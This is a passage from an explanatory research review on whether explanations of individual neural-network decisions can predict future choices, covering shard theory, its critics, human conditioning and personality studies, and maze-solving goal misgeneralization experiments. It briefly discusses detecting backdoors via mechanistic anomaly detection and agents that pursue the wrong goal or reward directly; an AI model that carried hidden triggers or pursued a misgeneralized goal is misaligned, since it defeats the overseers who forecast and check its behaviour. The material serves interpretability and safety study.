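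Some evidence suggests that real models have sparse interactions. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid different sets of words in a film review and recorded how strongly a small language model still classified it as positive. They then fitted decision trees to the results and extracted the interactions between words. The reviews had at least 256 words, so there were at least 2^256 possible terms, yet about 200 predicted the model's output as well as the full set of trees did. Purely additive fits stopped improving with more data, while fits with interactions kept improving. The large interactions were also mostly hierarchical, meaning that when a group of words mattered together, the smaller groups within it usually mattered too. This makes the interactions easier to find.

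These results show that a model's response to altered versions of *one* input can be learnable. Composition also requires that the 200 terms for one review help predict the model's response to the next. Butler and colleagues fitted a separate rule to each input, so they didn't test this.

### Four ways the inference can fail

**A feature changes its meaning.** In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activations of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then fed the model a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored factual answers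 as non-factual and vice versa. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In another experiment, pushing the activations in the same direction had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

A defender can reply that the reversal mostly affected the topic of the conversation, and that the researchers found it by looking inside the model. Others can do the same to retest what a feature represents before relying on it in a new context. This seems right, but the test needs questions with known answers on the affected topic. Someone who had checked only the general science questions would have found little wrong. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't establish that the model uses the direction they studied to choose answers. Their result is therefore more direct evidence against the label "factual" than evidence that a decision feature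 changed its role.

**A heuristic is active only in contexts nobody sampled.** In Dietrich and List's example, an observer who has never seen someone choose when luxury goods are on offer can't know how those goods would change that person's motivation. In a network, patching between the explained cases can miss a heuristic that was inactive in all of them, as it missed unit *h* in the lamp-and-bell models.

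A researcher can reduce the risk of missing a heuristic by sampling more widely. If a heuristic is active in 1% of situations, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing it. Any heuristic still missed is probably rare among situations from the same source, but it may be common where people later use the model.

Reading the weights exposed *h*, but the weights of a real trained network are much harder to read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current sparse dictionary learning methods, which break activations down into simpler features, identify which features are active but not the mechanisms in the parameters that produce them. A researcher who doesn't already suspect a particular dormant heuristic has no dependable way to find it.

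**The combination rule changes.** Even if the features keep their meanings and the heuristics are all familiar, influences that added up in the sampled cases might block each other elsewhere. Butler and colleagues switched off sets of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a version of the language model Llama 3.1. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect on accuracy in deeper layers than in earlier ones. An additive account that works for early layers may therefore fail for later ones.

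Defenders can treat a change of rule as one more interaction. If a single context feature switches ten additive features from one set of weights to another, the researcher needs 22 parameters instead of 11, which is still far fewer than 1,024. But each further switch can double the number, so this works only if there are few switches and the researcher can find them.

Researchers can test this failure more directly from inside the model than the other three. They can patch two components separately and then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. If the influences are additive, patches that move the score by 2 and by 1 separately should move it by 3 together. A joint effect of 1 would suggest that one component blocks the other. As with the lamp and bell, patching can create combinations that the original prompts lacked, but some of those combinations may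 never occur when the model runs normally. The result could also differ in untested contexts.

The familiar features may all be present while a new heuristic determines the model's choice. Further training can add a heuristic that didn't exist when researchers built their account, and some heuristics appear only on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can't predict what these heuristics will do from a list of the familiar features.

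If the account can't predict the choice after a takeover, its defender needs at least a way to tell that it no longer applies. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to provide this warning by flagging outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that starts with trusted inputs, on which the model works normally. The method makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how much each change disturbs the model's output on the trusted inputs and on a new one. If the new output depends on the same mechanisms, the disturbances should rise and fall together. A weak correlation is a warning sign that researchers can detect without understanding either mechanism.

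Keenan and colleagues tested their method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model to change its behaviour. It detected these well in both image and language models. Heuristics that arise in ordinary training may overlap more with the model's normal mechanisms and be harder to separate from them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many other detectors and found that some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Anomaly detection could also catch a heuristic that was absent from the sampled decisions when it first becomes active. But this requires running the model on the new input, and although a warning would give the researcher reason to withdraw a forecast, it wouldn't provide a better one.

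## How does shard theory say contextual heuristics form and combine?

A researcher who has explained many of a model's choices may still not know when each heuristic is active, and may have missed some heuristics altogether. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in September 2022, offers indirect evidence about this. They propose that past rewards create an agent's heuristics, so each heuristic should be active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Someone who knew a model's training history would then have some idea of its behaviour before explaining any of its choices.

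Pope and Turner developed the theory for people and expect it to apply to AI systems that learn in similar ways. They start from *reinforcement learning*, in which a reward signal strengthens the computations that led to it. They assume the human cortex starts out more or less random and learns partly from reward and partly by predicting its own inputs. Genes can build simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar. But they argue that genes can't directly wire in a fear of death, because the concept of death forms through learning and has no predictable location in the brain. In their view, people therefore learn most of what they value, guided by simple rewards.

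### From a taste of juice to a plan

Shard theory's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. When the baby first tastes some, the sugar triggers the reward circuit. *Credit assignment*, the process that determines which computations a reward affects, then strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, which might include those that moved the baby's hand towards a juice pouch. After some repetition, the baby has a crude heuristic: if there is juice in front of you, grab it and drink.

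This heuristic does nothing when the pouch is out of sight. But the baby is also learning to predict what it will see and hear, which gives it a simple world model that can represent juice behind its back. One day the baby happens to turn around and sees the pouch, which activates the old heuristic, and the baby drinks. The reward now also strengthens turning around when the baby's world model places juice behind it. This new heuristic can therefore be activated by the baby's representation of where the juice is, even when the baby can't see it.

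As this repeats, more heuristics become tied to the baby's concept of juice. Pope and Turner call these heuristics *subshards*, and together they make up the *juice-shard*. Some subshards amount to primitive planning. For example, one might trigger any movement that the baby predicts will bring a juice pouch into view. On this account, most shards steer towards things the agent has a concept of, such as juice, and few steer towards reward itself.

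Other rewards build other shards, for company or for toys, and these can conflict. A baby that kept turning between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course. Pope and Turner call the influence of shards on this planner *bidding*. When the juice-shard is active, it affects the planner in ways that have made plans leading to juice more likely in the past, perhaps by bringing back a memory of drinking juice. The term may suggest more calculation than they intend, since most shards do no planning of their own and only repeat what reward has strengthened. There is no reason to expect the juice-shard to make the baby think about a juice pouch if that thought has never influenced the baby's plans before.

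*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward centre. Credit assignment then forms a friendship shard by strengthening and generalising the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke.

### What shards would mean for prediction

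If Pope and Turner are right, a forecaster can expect the decision features to be mostly concepts in the model's world model, and each shard to activate in situations roughly like those in which reward strengthened it. Shards should also recur because, according to the wiki entry *shard theory*, last edited in January 2026, a shard that leads to reinforcement becomes more likely to trigger again when the network receives similar inputs.

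In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner thinks the man strongly activated their shards for deference because reward had strengthened those shards in similar situations. He argues that shard theory also rules some things out. Under the theory, it would be surprising if normal people became particularly deferential around chihuahuas.

But this is a weak test, because almost any theory of learning would predict more deference to a man in a lab coat than to a small dog, and so would a theory on which people rationally defer to apparent experts. A better test would use a case where a person's history of reward and their present interests favour different actions. It would also need a measure, fixed in advance, of how similar two situations are. For example, a chef's jacket looks quite like a lab coat, but we can't tell from the theory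 whether it would activate the same shard.

Shard theory is less specific about how shards combine. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarised and criticised the theory in December 2022, notes that it makes no specific claims about the form of the shards' bids, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner turns bids into an action. The theory's predictions depend on these details.

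One commenter compared bidding to a theory of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. In that theory, separate brain regions specialise in behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing predators. Each region sends a bid whose strength reflects how valuable its behaviour seems at that moment. The brain suppresses every behaviour by default and allows only the one with the strongest bid.

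Suppose a baby chooses in this way between a juice pouch on its left, with a bid of 3, and a friendly adult and a toy on its right, with a bid of 2 each. The baby turns left because the juice has the strongest single bid. If bids for the same direction were added together, the baby would turn right by 4 to 3.

If shards combine by weighted vote, some might hardly ever affect the outcome. One critic points out that a mix of shards does not imply a mix of behaviour, because a group of shards that usually agree can control the agent if they hold enough of the weight. Switching off one of the other shards would then usually change nothing, and a researcher might conclude it was irrelevant, even though it could still decide the outcome when the dominant group was divided.

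Shards can also affect which situations the agent gets into. In one of Chan's examples, a "be healthy" shard steers him away from a candy store, which prevents his candy shard from becoming active. A researcher could explain a year of such a person's choices without finding the candy shard, then make a bad forecast when a colleague puts sweets on the person's desk. A larger sample of ordinary choices wouldn't help much, because the person avoids the situations that would activate the shard.

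While an agent is still learning, avoidance can also make old explanations out of date. Chan gives a toy model in which each shard produces one logit, and the agent follows each shard with a probability calculated from those logits. If the health and candy shards start with equal logits, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises the health shard's logit by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the agent follows the candy shard only about 5% of the time. When the gap reaches 5, this falls below 1%. An explanation that correctly cited the candy shard for an early choice would then be a poor guide to later ones.

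A network whose training has ended avoids this problem, though its shards might still interact in new ways. The *shard theory* entry suggests that negotiation between shards could help explain how people's values change through moral reflection. If so, reflection could give a shard more or less influence over a new choice than it had over the explained ones, and the forecaster would see no new reward indicating the change.

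Forecasts about one model may not hold for another. Shard theorists expect the values an agent acquires to depend heavily on the order of its experiences. In a simple case, an agent expects little from any route it hasn't tried and always takes the best route it knows. Once it finds a rewarding route, it keeps taking it and never discovers better ones. Chan cites an experiment in which changing the random seed and the order of the training data made copies of the language model BERT generalise differently.

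Shard theorists believe that people could learn to predict an agent's values from its training, and even design training that reliably produces the values they want. People could then make forecasts without explaining any individual choices. Chan agrees that a suitable procedure exists in principle but expects it to be hard to find. He trained four small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), using the same full dataset at every step and changing only the random seed. Networks of this kind represent numbers as waves, and these four relied on different frequencies. Three used four main frequencies and the other used three, while a colleague's network had used five. Training data alone therefore didn't determine the mechanism. The networks may still give the same answers, so this is better evidence against predicting mechanisms from training than against predicting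 behaviour.

### Is there a theory here?

Chan finds it obvious that agents consist of context-dependent pieces, because you can divide almost any policy (a rule for choosing actions) into fragments, even that of a perfectly rational agent. For example, you could describe a chess program that searches for checkmate as a huge list of rules of the form "in this position, play this move". Pope and Turner make the more substantial claim that the pieces are about different things, such as juice or ice cream, but Chan says this doesn't match his own internal experience.

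Another critic thinks shard theory reframes what many machine learning researchers already assume about neural networks, that they are sets of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always taken this assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions. In his view, heuristics chain together and interlock, and gradually build up into intelligence and agency. He also wants to explain how this structure develops.

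A shallow function responds to the input by directly making an output more likely. If such effects add up, measuring one in a single case is useful in other cases too. An interlocking heuristic may instead affect a choice by creating the conditions that activate another heuristic. An earlier heuristic made the baby turn around, which let it see the juice pouch and grab it. "The baby grabbed the juice because it was in view" correctly explains the last step, but isn't enough to predict what the baby will do when the juice is behind it.

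Interlocking could also make some predictions easier. If many heuristics depend on the same concept of juice, a change in the baby's belief about where the juice is should affect all of them. A researcher who had found this concept could then predict several changes in behaviour without examining each heuristic separately.

To test Turner's picture, researchers must be able to recognise a shard; otherwise, a defender can blame any failed forecast on a shard that nobody had listed. Chan could find no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. A commenter who thought the theory was broadly correct also wanted a mathematical description that would answer questions such as how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons move between shards during training.

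Turner later said he had been working on pseudocode for how shards might plan and reflect, but burned out before getting past the introductory material. He also thought theoretical progress had become less important, since he hadn't yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems. He turned to experiments, and believes the maze-solving network provided evidence of several shards whose influence depends on the situation. The experiments are a reasonable response to the charge that nobody can test the theory, though evidence of context-dependent influences in one network doesn't provide a general definition of a shard.

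The claims about bargaining are more speculative. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. But the *shard theory* entry also describes shards in large networks that are sophisticated enough to model as players in negotiation games, and suggests that this could explain *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement. One commenter doubted that sophisticated game theory happens between shards in the brain, but considered the claim an interesting, testable prediction.

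A different critic asked how simple shards could become negotiators. Shard theory's account starts with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with competing agents that have their own beliefs and desires. The critic objected that it leaves out the steps in between, and so recreates the puzzle of how heuristics become agents inside the head. Turner agreed that the account has a substantial gap.

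The juice example doesn't require any negotiation, so the account of how heuristics form could be right even if the account of bargaining is wrong. Prediction would probably be easier in that case, because each shard would respond to its present context in a fixed way, like a thermostat. A shard that negotiates might give way now in return for a preferred outcome later, so explaining its influence on one choice would also require knowing about other situations.

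### Might the shards become one goal?

According to Chan, shard theorists expect *agentic* shards, which pursue a goal strategically in all contexts, to end up in control. One commenter therefore asked why any other shards should survive. Another replied that an integrated agent's systems for planning, evaluating and acting are all made of shards. On this view, greater coherence would change how the shards work together without replacing them.

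Chan expects agents to become more agentic as they become more coherent, but he doesn't know whether one shard would win or many would merge. The critic who called the theory a reframing thinks its advocates neglect this question because they are so determined to rebut the idea of a rational maximiser. The critic would like a theory of the whole spectrum between a heuristic and an agent that judges everything by its consequences. People's ordinary concern for others, for example, can develop into a utilitarian outlook of that kind.

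Chan also gives a reason to expect a single goal related to reward. Reinforcement learning selects agents that achieve high reward. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer features remain perfectly correlated with reward, so an agent that pursues an imperfect substitute should lose out to one that pursues reward directly. Turner objects that this kind of argument ignores whether learning can actually produce the favoured agent. He imagines a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but little about animals, and who concludes that wolves will eventually evolve sniper rifles because rifles would make them much fitter.

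Turner's analogy shows that a trait needs more than an advantage to develop, since there also has to be a path to it. But a network could develop a unified goal far more easily than a wolf could evolve a rifle, so the analogy gives little reason to expect separate shards to last. Whether they last depends on how training changes real networks.

After heuristics merge completely, forecasters could predict behaviour from the resulting goal, if they could identify it. Explanations from before the merger could mislead them. For example, an agent that once turned around whenever there was juice behind it might now do so only when juice serves its wider goal. Forecasting would probably be hardest during a partial merger, when the new goal overrides some heuristics but not others.

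### What the human evidence supports

*Shard Theory* (2024), a review of whether the theory is true of humans, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. In one set of experiments, participants had to find a circle of a particular colour, and some colours earned them money. They became faster at finding these colours, which immediately captured their attention. The effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. Past reward made a feature more influential when it appeared again, which is roughly what Pope and Turner would predict.

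But besides conditioning, people learn a great deal by imitating and listening to others, and the review suggests that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from these sources. Conditioning also doesn't require a person to have a concept of what they come to want, which is a problem for the claim that shards mostly attach to concepts.

The review's main criticism is that shard theory neglects conscious, top-down control. Someone on a diet may reach for a juice box, decide to have water instead, and then change their mind again if they recall a claim that dieting is bad for mental health. Such reasoning connects experiences from different contexts, so a person's past choices around juice may not predict the next one. Top-down control also often fails, as addiction shows, which counts against the claim that agentic shards reliably take over. The review compares the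 theory with existing research and doesn't test it directly, but these are real gaps in an account of human decisions.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that the high heritability of many human values contradicts shard theory's core claims. Responding to a similar objection, Turner said that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, though evolution probably didn't hardcode it. Genes might instead affect how particular brain regions learn or how their neurons are initially connected. Heritability would then be compatible with learned values, but those values would be harder to predict from experience, because two people with the same history of reward could end up with different ones.

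Personality research provides better evidence that conduct can vary with context and still be predictable. The psychologist Walter Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes Theodore Newcomb's study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Newcomb expected outgoing boys to be outgoing everywhere, and recorded measures such as how much of the time each boy talked at table. The average correlation between the boys' behaviour in different situations was only about 0.14. Researchers found similar results for decades, and many treated the variation as noise they could remove by averaging each person's behaviour across situations.

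Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that part of this variation is itself a stable characteristic of the person. They draw on observations of children aged 7 to 13 at another summer camp, a residential treatment programme for behaviour problems. To find out which features of a situation mattered, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children, then analysed the qualifications in their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an interaction was positive or negative and whether the other person was an adult or a child.

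The researchers used these features to choose five situations:

- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult punished the child with time out from an activity;
- a peer approached the child in a friendly way;
- an adult praised the child.

Observers watched the children over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours each. The researchers scored each child's verbal aggression in each situation relative to what was normal for that situation, to adjust for the fact that teasing, for example, provokes almost everyone. They divided each child's record into two samples and correlated the child's five scores in one sample with the five scores in the other. If the remaining variation were just noise, these correlations would average zero.

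Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when a peer was friendly. The correlation between this child's two profiles was 0.89, and for child 28 it was 0.49. Neither is very strong evidence alone, because with only five situations, two unrelated profiles would correlate at 0.49 or above about one time in five, and at 0.89 or above about one time in fifty. Mischel and Shoda conclude from the wider camp data that people have distinctive and stable "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles. Mischel reports a similar pattern in a study of college students, whose behaviour was stable within a type of situation but varied a lot between types.

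Predictions of this kind depend on describing situations by the right features. The feature "in the woodwork class" applies to only one activity, but "warned by an adult" can apply almost anywhere. An observer who knows how a child responds to warnings can therefore predict the response to a new warning in a new place. The cautious predictor in the theory of reason-based choice likewise treats different situations as the same when their relevant properties match.

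The profiles don't show that explanations compose in the more demanding cases. Knowing how a child responds to teasing and to praise doesn't establish how the child will respond when a peer teases them while an adult praises them. The data also don't show that reinforcement produced the profiles. Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles through a system of beliefs, expectations, emotions and goals, so a person can have a stable profile without being purely heuristic-driven.

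### What would count against shard theory?

Causal explanations of single decisions could add up to predictions even if shard theory is false. The arithmetic heuristics in language models, for example, might be predictable even if they came from learning to predict text, with no reward involved. Shard theory could also be true without making useful forecasts possible, since a network could contain too many interacting shards for anyone to track.

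Chan recommends testing the theory's central claims on small neural networks. Researchers could reward a behaviour in some contexts but not others, and decide in advance which new contexts count as similar to the rewarded ones. Pope and Turner expect reinforced computations to generalise, so some spread of the behaviour to similar contexts would be consistent with their account of activation, but an equally strong effect in dissimilar contexts would count against it.

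Another test would be to disable the parts of a network that seem to make up one shard. If Pope and Turner are right, this should mainly affect choices in the contexts where that shard is active. If researchers repeatedly found they couldn't weaken one influence without changing all the others by a similar amount, a single shared goal would be a better explanation than separate shards. They would have to check that the damage hadn't made the network worse at everything.

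Some shard theorists also claim that a large transformer (the usual design for language models) and a large convolutional network (often used for images) would acquire similar values if trained on the same data in the same order. Clear differences between their values would refute this claim, but not the basic account of how reward strengthens heuristics. Researchers could also repeat the tests throughout a long training run. If context steadily lost its influence and a single objective came to predict the network's choices in unfamiliar situations, shards would at most describe an early stage of learning.

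## How well did a few features predict a maze-solving network's choices?

Turner's work on the maze-solving network is an early direct test of whether a few recurring features can predict a model's choices. He and his co-authors took the network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). That paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

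In one of those demonstrations, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. In another, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse still went to the corner. As with the red doors in Hubinger's example, both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had earned full reward in training.

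Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed at random inside a larger region at the top right. The larger the region, the more often the network found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept some tendency to go to the corner until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5 × 5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters and reached the cheese in almost every training maze. In new mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. It very rarely gets stuck somewhere unexpected, according to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*.

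### Predicting what happens at the fork

These mazes have no loops, so there is one direct path to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The two paths usually start out the same and split at the *decision square*, as Mini and colleagues call it. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and reaching the cheese doesn't show whether the network is attracted to the cheese or the corner.

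The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the network once in each. They discarded mazes with no decision square and mazes with the cheese in the 5 × 5 training region, which left 5,239. They then tried to predict whether the network reached the cheese from three distances:

1. the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
2. the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
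3. the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

Their method, logistic regression, multiplies each distance by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so it assumes an additive combination rule. All three weights were negative, so the network is less likely to reach the cheese as any of the distances grows. The researchers fitted the weights on a random 80% of the mazes, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The average accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese.

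A test set of this size has about 1,048 mazes. Always guessing "cheese" gets about 300 of them wrong, and predicting from the three distances gets about 184 wrong. The error rate falls from 28.6% to 17.6%, so most of the errors remain.

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. The network chooses its moves at random according to probabilities it computes, and the researchers ran it only once per maze. If it reaches the cheese in 80% of runs of a maze, even a forecaster who knew that figure would be wrong one time in five. Running each maze many times would show how much of the 17.6% error rate is due to chance. Other errors could come from the additive rule. Team member monte m plotted how often the network reached the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner, and the plot showed a clear but non-linear relationship, which a weighted sum may fit only roughly.

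Chance also makes it hard to judge the effect of the second distance. A longer path gives the network more opportunities to wander off, so it could reach distant cheese less often even if distance had no effect on its decision. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, also looked at the first move from the decision square in mazes the team had edited by hand. Adding steps between that square and the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, reliably made a move towards the cheese less likely. This is a causal test of a single decision. Similar edits supported an effect of the distance from cheese to corner, while edits to the third distance were harder to make and had mixed results.

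### Which features survived

The researchers had started with eleven candidate features. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks in the maze, with each pair measured both in steps and in a straight line. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left of the grid. They first tried to predict the outcome from each feature alone. Five did worse than always guessing "cheese": the bottom-left distance, and four measures of how far the decision square was from the corner or the training region.

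The other six features were strongly correlated. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. When features are this correlated, a regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and may even give one the wrong sign. So the researchers fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits and kept the three whose weights never changed sign. Of the three rejected features, one ended up with a weight near zero, and the other two had the opposite sign from when they were fitted alone. For example, more steps from the cheese to the corner predicted less cheese-finding when fitted alone, but more when fitted with the other five features.

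| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All six | 84.1% |

The six features together predicted slightly better than the three that the researchers kept and could defend as causes. Peli reached 84.5% with five, one of which made predictions worse when used alone. He avoids interpreting the extra features because their weights reverse and their contributions don't accumulate. This is sensible if the aim is to find causes, but someone who only wanted accurate predictions would keep them.

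The third distance, the straight-line distance to the cheese, adds little, and leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. This weakens the case that the network is heuristic-driven, because an agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and preferred earlier rewards, would respond to the number of steps to the cheese but not to the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues interpret the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking, much as shard theory would suggest. But Peli describes a fairly simple set of goals that might produce the two better-supported effects. The agent would gain value on every turn from being near the corner and extra value from the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. He doubts that such a model would predict well in detail, but the regressions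 don't exclude it.

The researchers also fitted the three distances to thirteen networks trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights for the distance from cheese to corner and for the number of steps were negative in all thirteen, though the weight on steps varied from −0.28 to −1.61. The weight for the third distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Two features therefore had effects in the same direction across related networks, but because each network got its own weights, this doesn't show that the rule for one network predicts the choices of another.

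### Looking for the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues visually identified eleven channels that were active where the cheese was.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the network act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly through the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they carry something else too.

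A broader measure gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the network's move probabilities over every open square. Activations from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26%, and activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%, more than two-thirds as much. For eleven channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The average may hide large changes at a few important squares, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

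They also tried to redirect the network by hand. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to a high value. The network often headed for that part of the maze, although they changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. The edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, and the network sometimes ignored it, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

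To measure this, the researchers converted the probability that the network goes straight to the target into an average per step (a geometric mean). In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference compounds with each step, so on a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the network goes straight to the target about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% for a score of 0.695.

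Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Real cheese changes the image, so it can affect every part of the network that responds to cheese, while an edit affects only the parts that depend on the edited channels. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find. This is plausible, but some of the gap might exist because a single raised activation poorly imitates the pattern real cheese produces. They could separate the two explanations by copying all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square and measuring the same score. If the network does have other mechanisms, a forecast based on the eleven channels would tend to underestimate the cheese's pull, and could fail wherever the missing mechanisms respond to something different.

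Other experiments provide evidence about the combination rule. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect, perhaps because the signal for cheese was already as strong as it could get. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the attraction to the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. If the strength of each influence simply rose and fell with its vector, adding and subtracting would have had opposite effects. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time did produce both effects, so these two changes combined without interfering. The cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original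 position.

The channels mostly show where the network registers the cheese, but predicting its choice also requires knowing whether it will go there. The three distances help with that, although the researchers fitted the weights on these distances to behaviour instead of deriving them from the channels. They had a partial rule for the choice and a partial account of the mechanism, but no calculation connecting the two.

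### How far does the result reach?

The study supports one part of the case for composition. A few features that recur from maze to maze predicted choices in held-out mazes, and two of those features passed causal tests. But the researchers fitted the rule to thousands of recorded outcomes instead of building it from explanations of individual choices, so they tested composition only indirectly. The test mazes also came from the same generator as the mazes used for fitting, so they were in-distribution for the rule, even though the network had trained only on mazes with cheese near the corner.

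A critic commenting on the post by Peli argued that the findings apply only to a narrow and artificial case, because slightly better training would produce a network that nearly always finds the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would then be almost perfect, and using the three distances could barely improve the predictions. Turner replied that the network was already very good at its training task, and that even the one trained with a 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the corner. He agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares during training might well produce a network that seeks cheese more generally.

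Later work gives each of them some support. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, and varied how many training mazes had it elsewhere. Under standard training, networks kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. So the misgeneralization also occurs outside the original networks, but a modest change in training removes most of it. The researchers also tested networks with the cheese in 122 different positions in a maze with fixed walls. The networks succeeded in more of those positions as the share of training mazes with cheese away from the corner increased. The study didn't try to predict individual choices from distances, so it doesn't replicate the 82.4%.

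In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 networks to find objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Some networks learned to find one object, and others learned to find a second afterwards. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the network reached first, with 100 runs for each pair. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no network had seen in training.

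For each network, they gave every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the data and predicted which object the network would choose more often in the remaining pairs. These predictions were correct 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training didn't require the networks to have consistent preferences, so this is good evidence that the observed choices carry over to new pairings. The figure isn't comparable with 82.4%, because predicting the majority of 100 runs avoids most of the chance variation that affects a single run.

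Brown and Young also predicted preferences from a network's training history alone, which is what shard theorists hope to do. Their model represents a network's preferences with ten numbers, matching the number of colours and shapes, and simulates how rewards in training would change them. The value of an object is a weighted sum of its features. Using the same 57 fitted settings for 298 networks, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze, the model predicted choices much better than chance. Settings fitted only to networks with one goal also worked for networks trained on two. A version with interactions between pairs of features did no better, though it also left out how training on one feature can change the value of another.

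These objects suit an additive rule because each is just a colour and a shape. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network and trained each network only once. The weights may be specific to their mazes, too. In their experiments, shape generally influenced the networks' preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a similar maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

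## What happens when a language model answers with many small heuristics?

The maze researchers had no way to calculate the network's choice from its internal parts. Nikankin and colleagues come much closer to such a calculation for short arithmetic problems. They studied four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), mainly Llama3-8B, and traced its answers to single neurons whose contributions they could measure separately.

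Each prompt consists of a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. The numbers run from 0 to 300, and the answer has to be a single *token*, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The researchers found the circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

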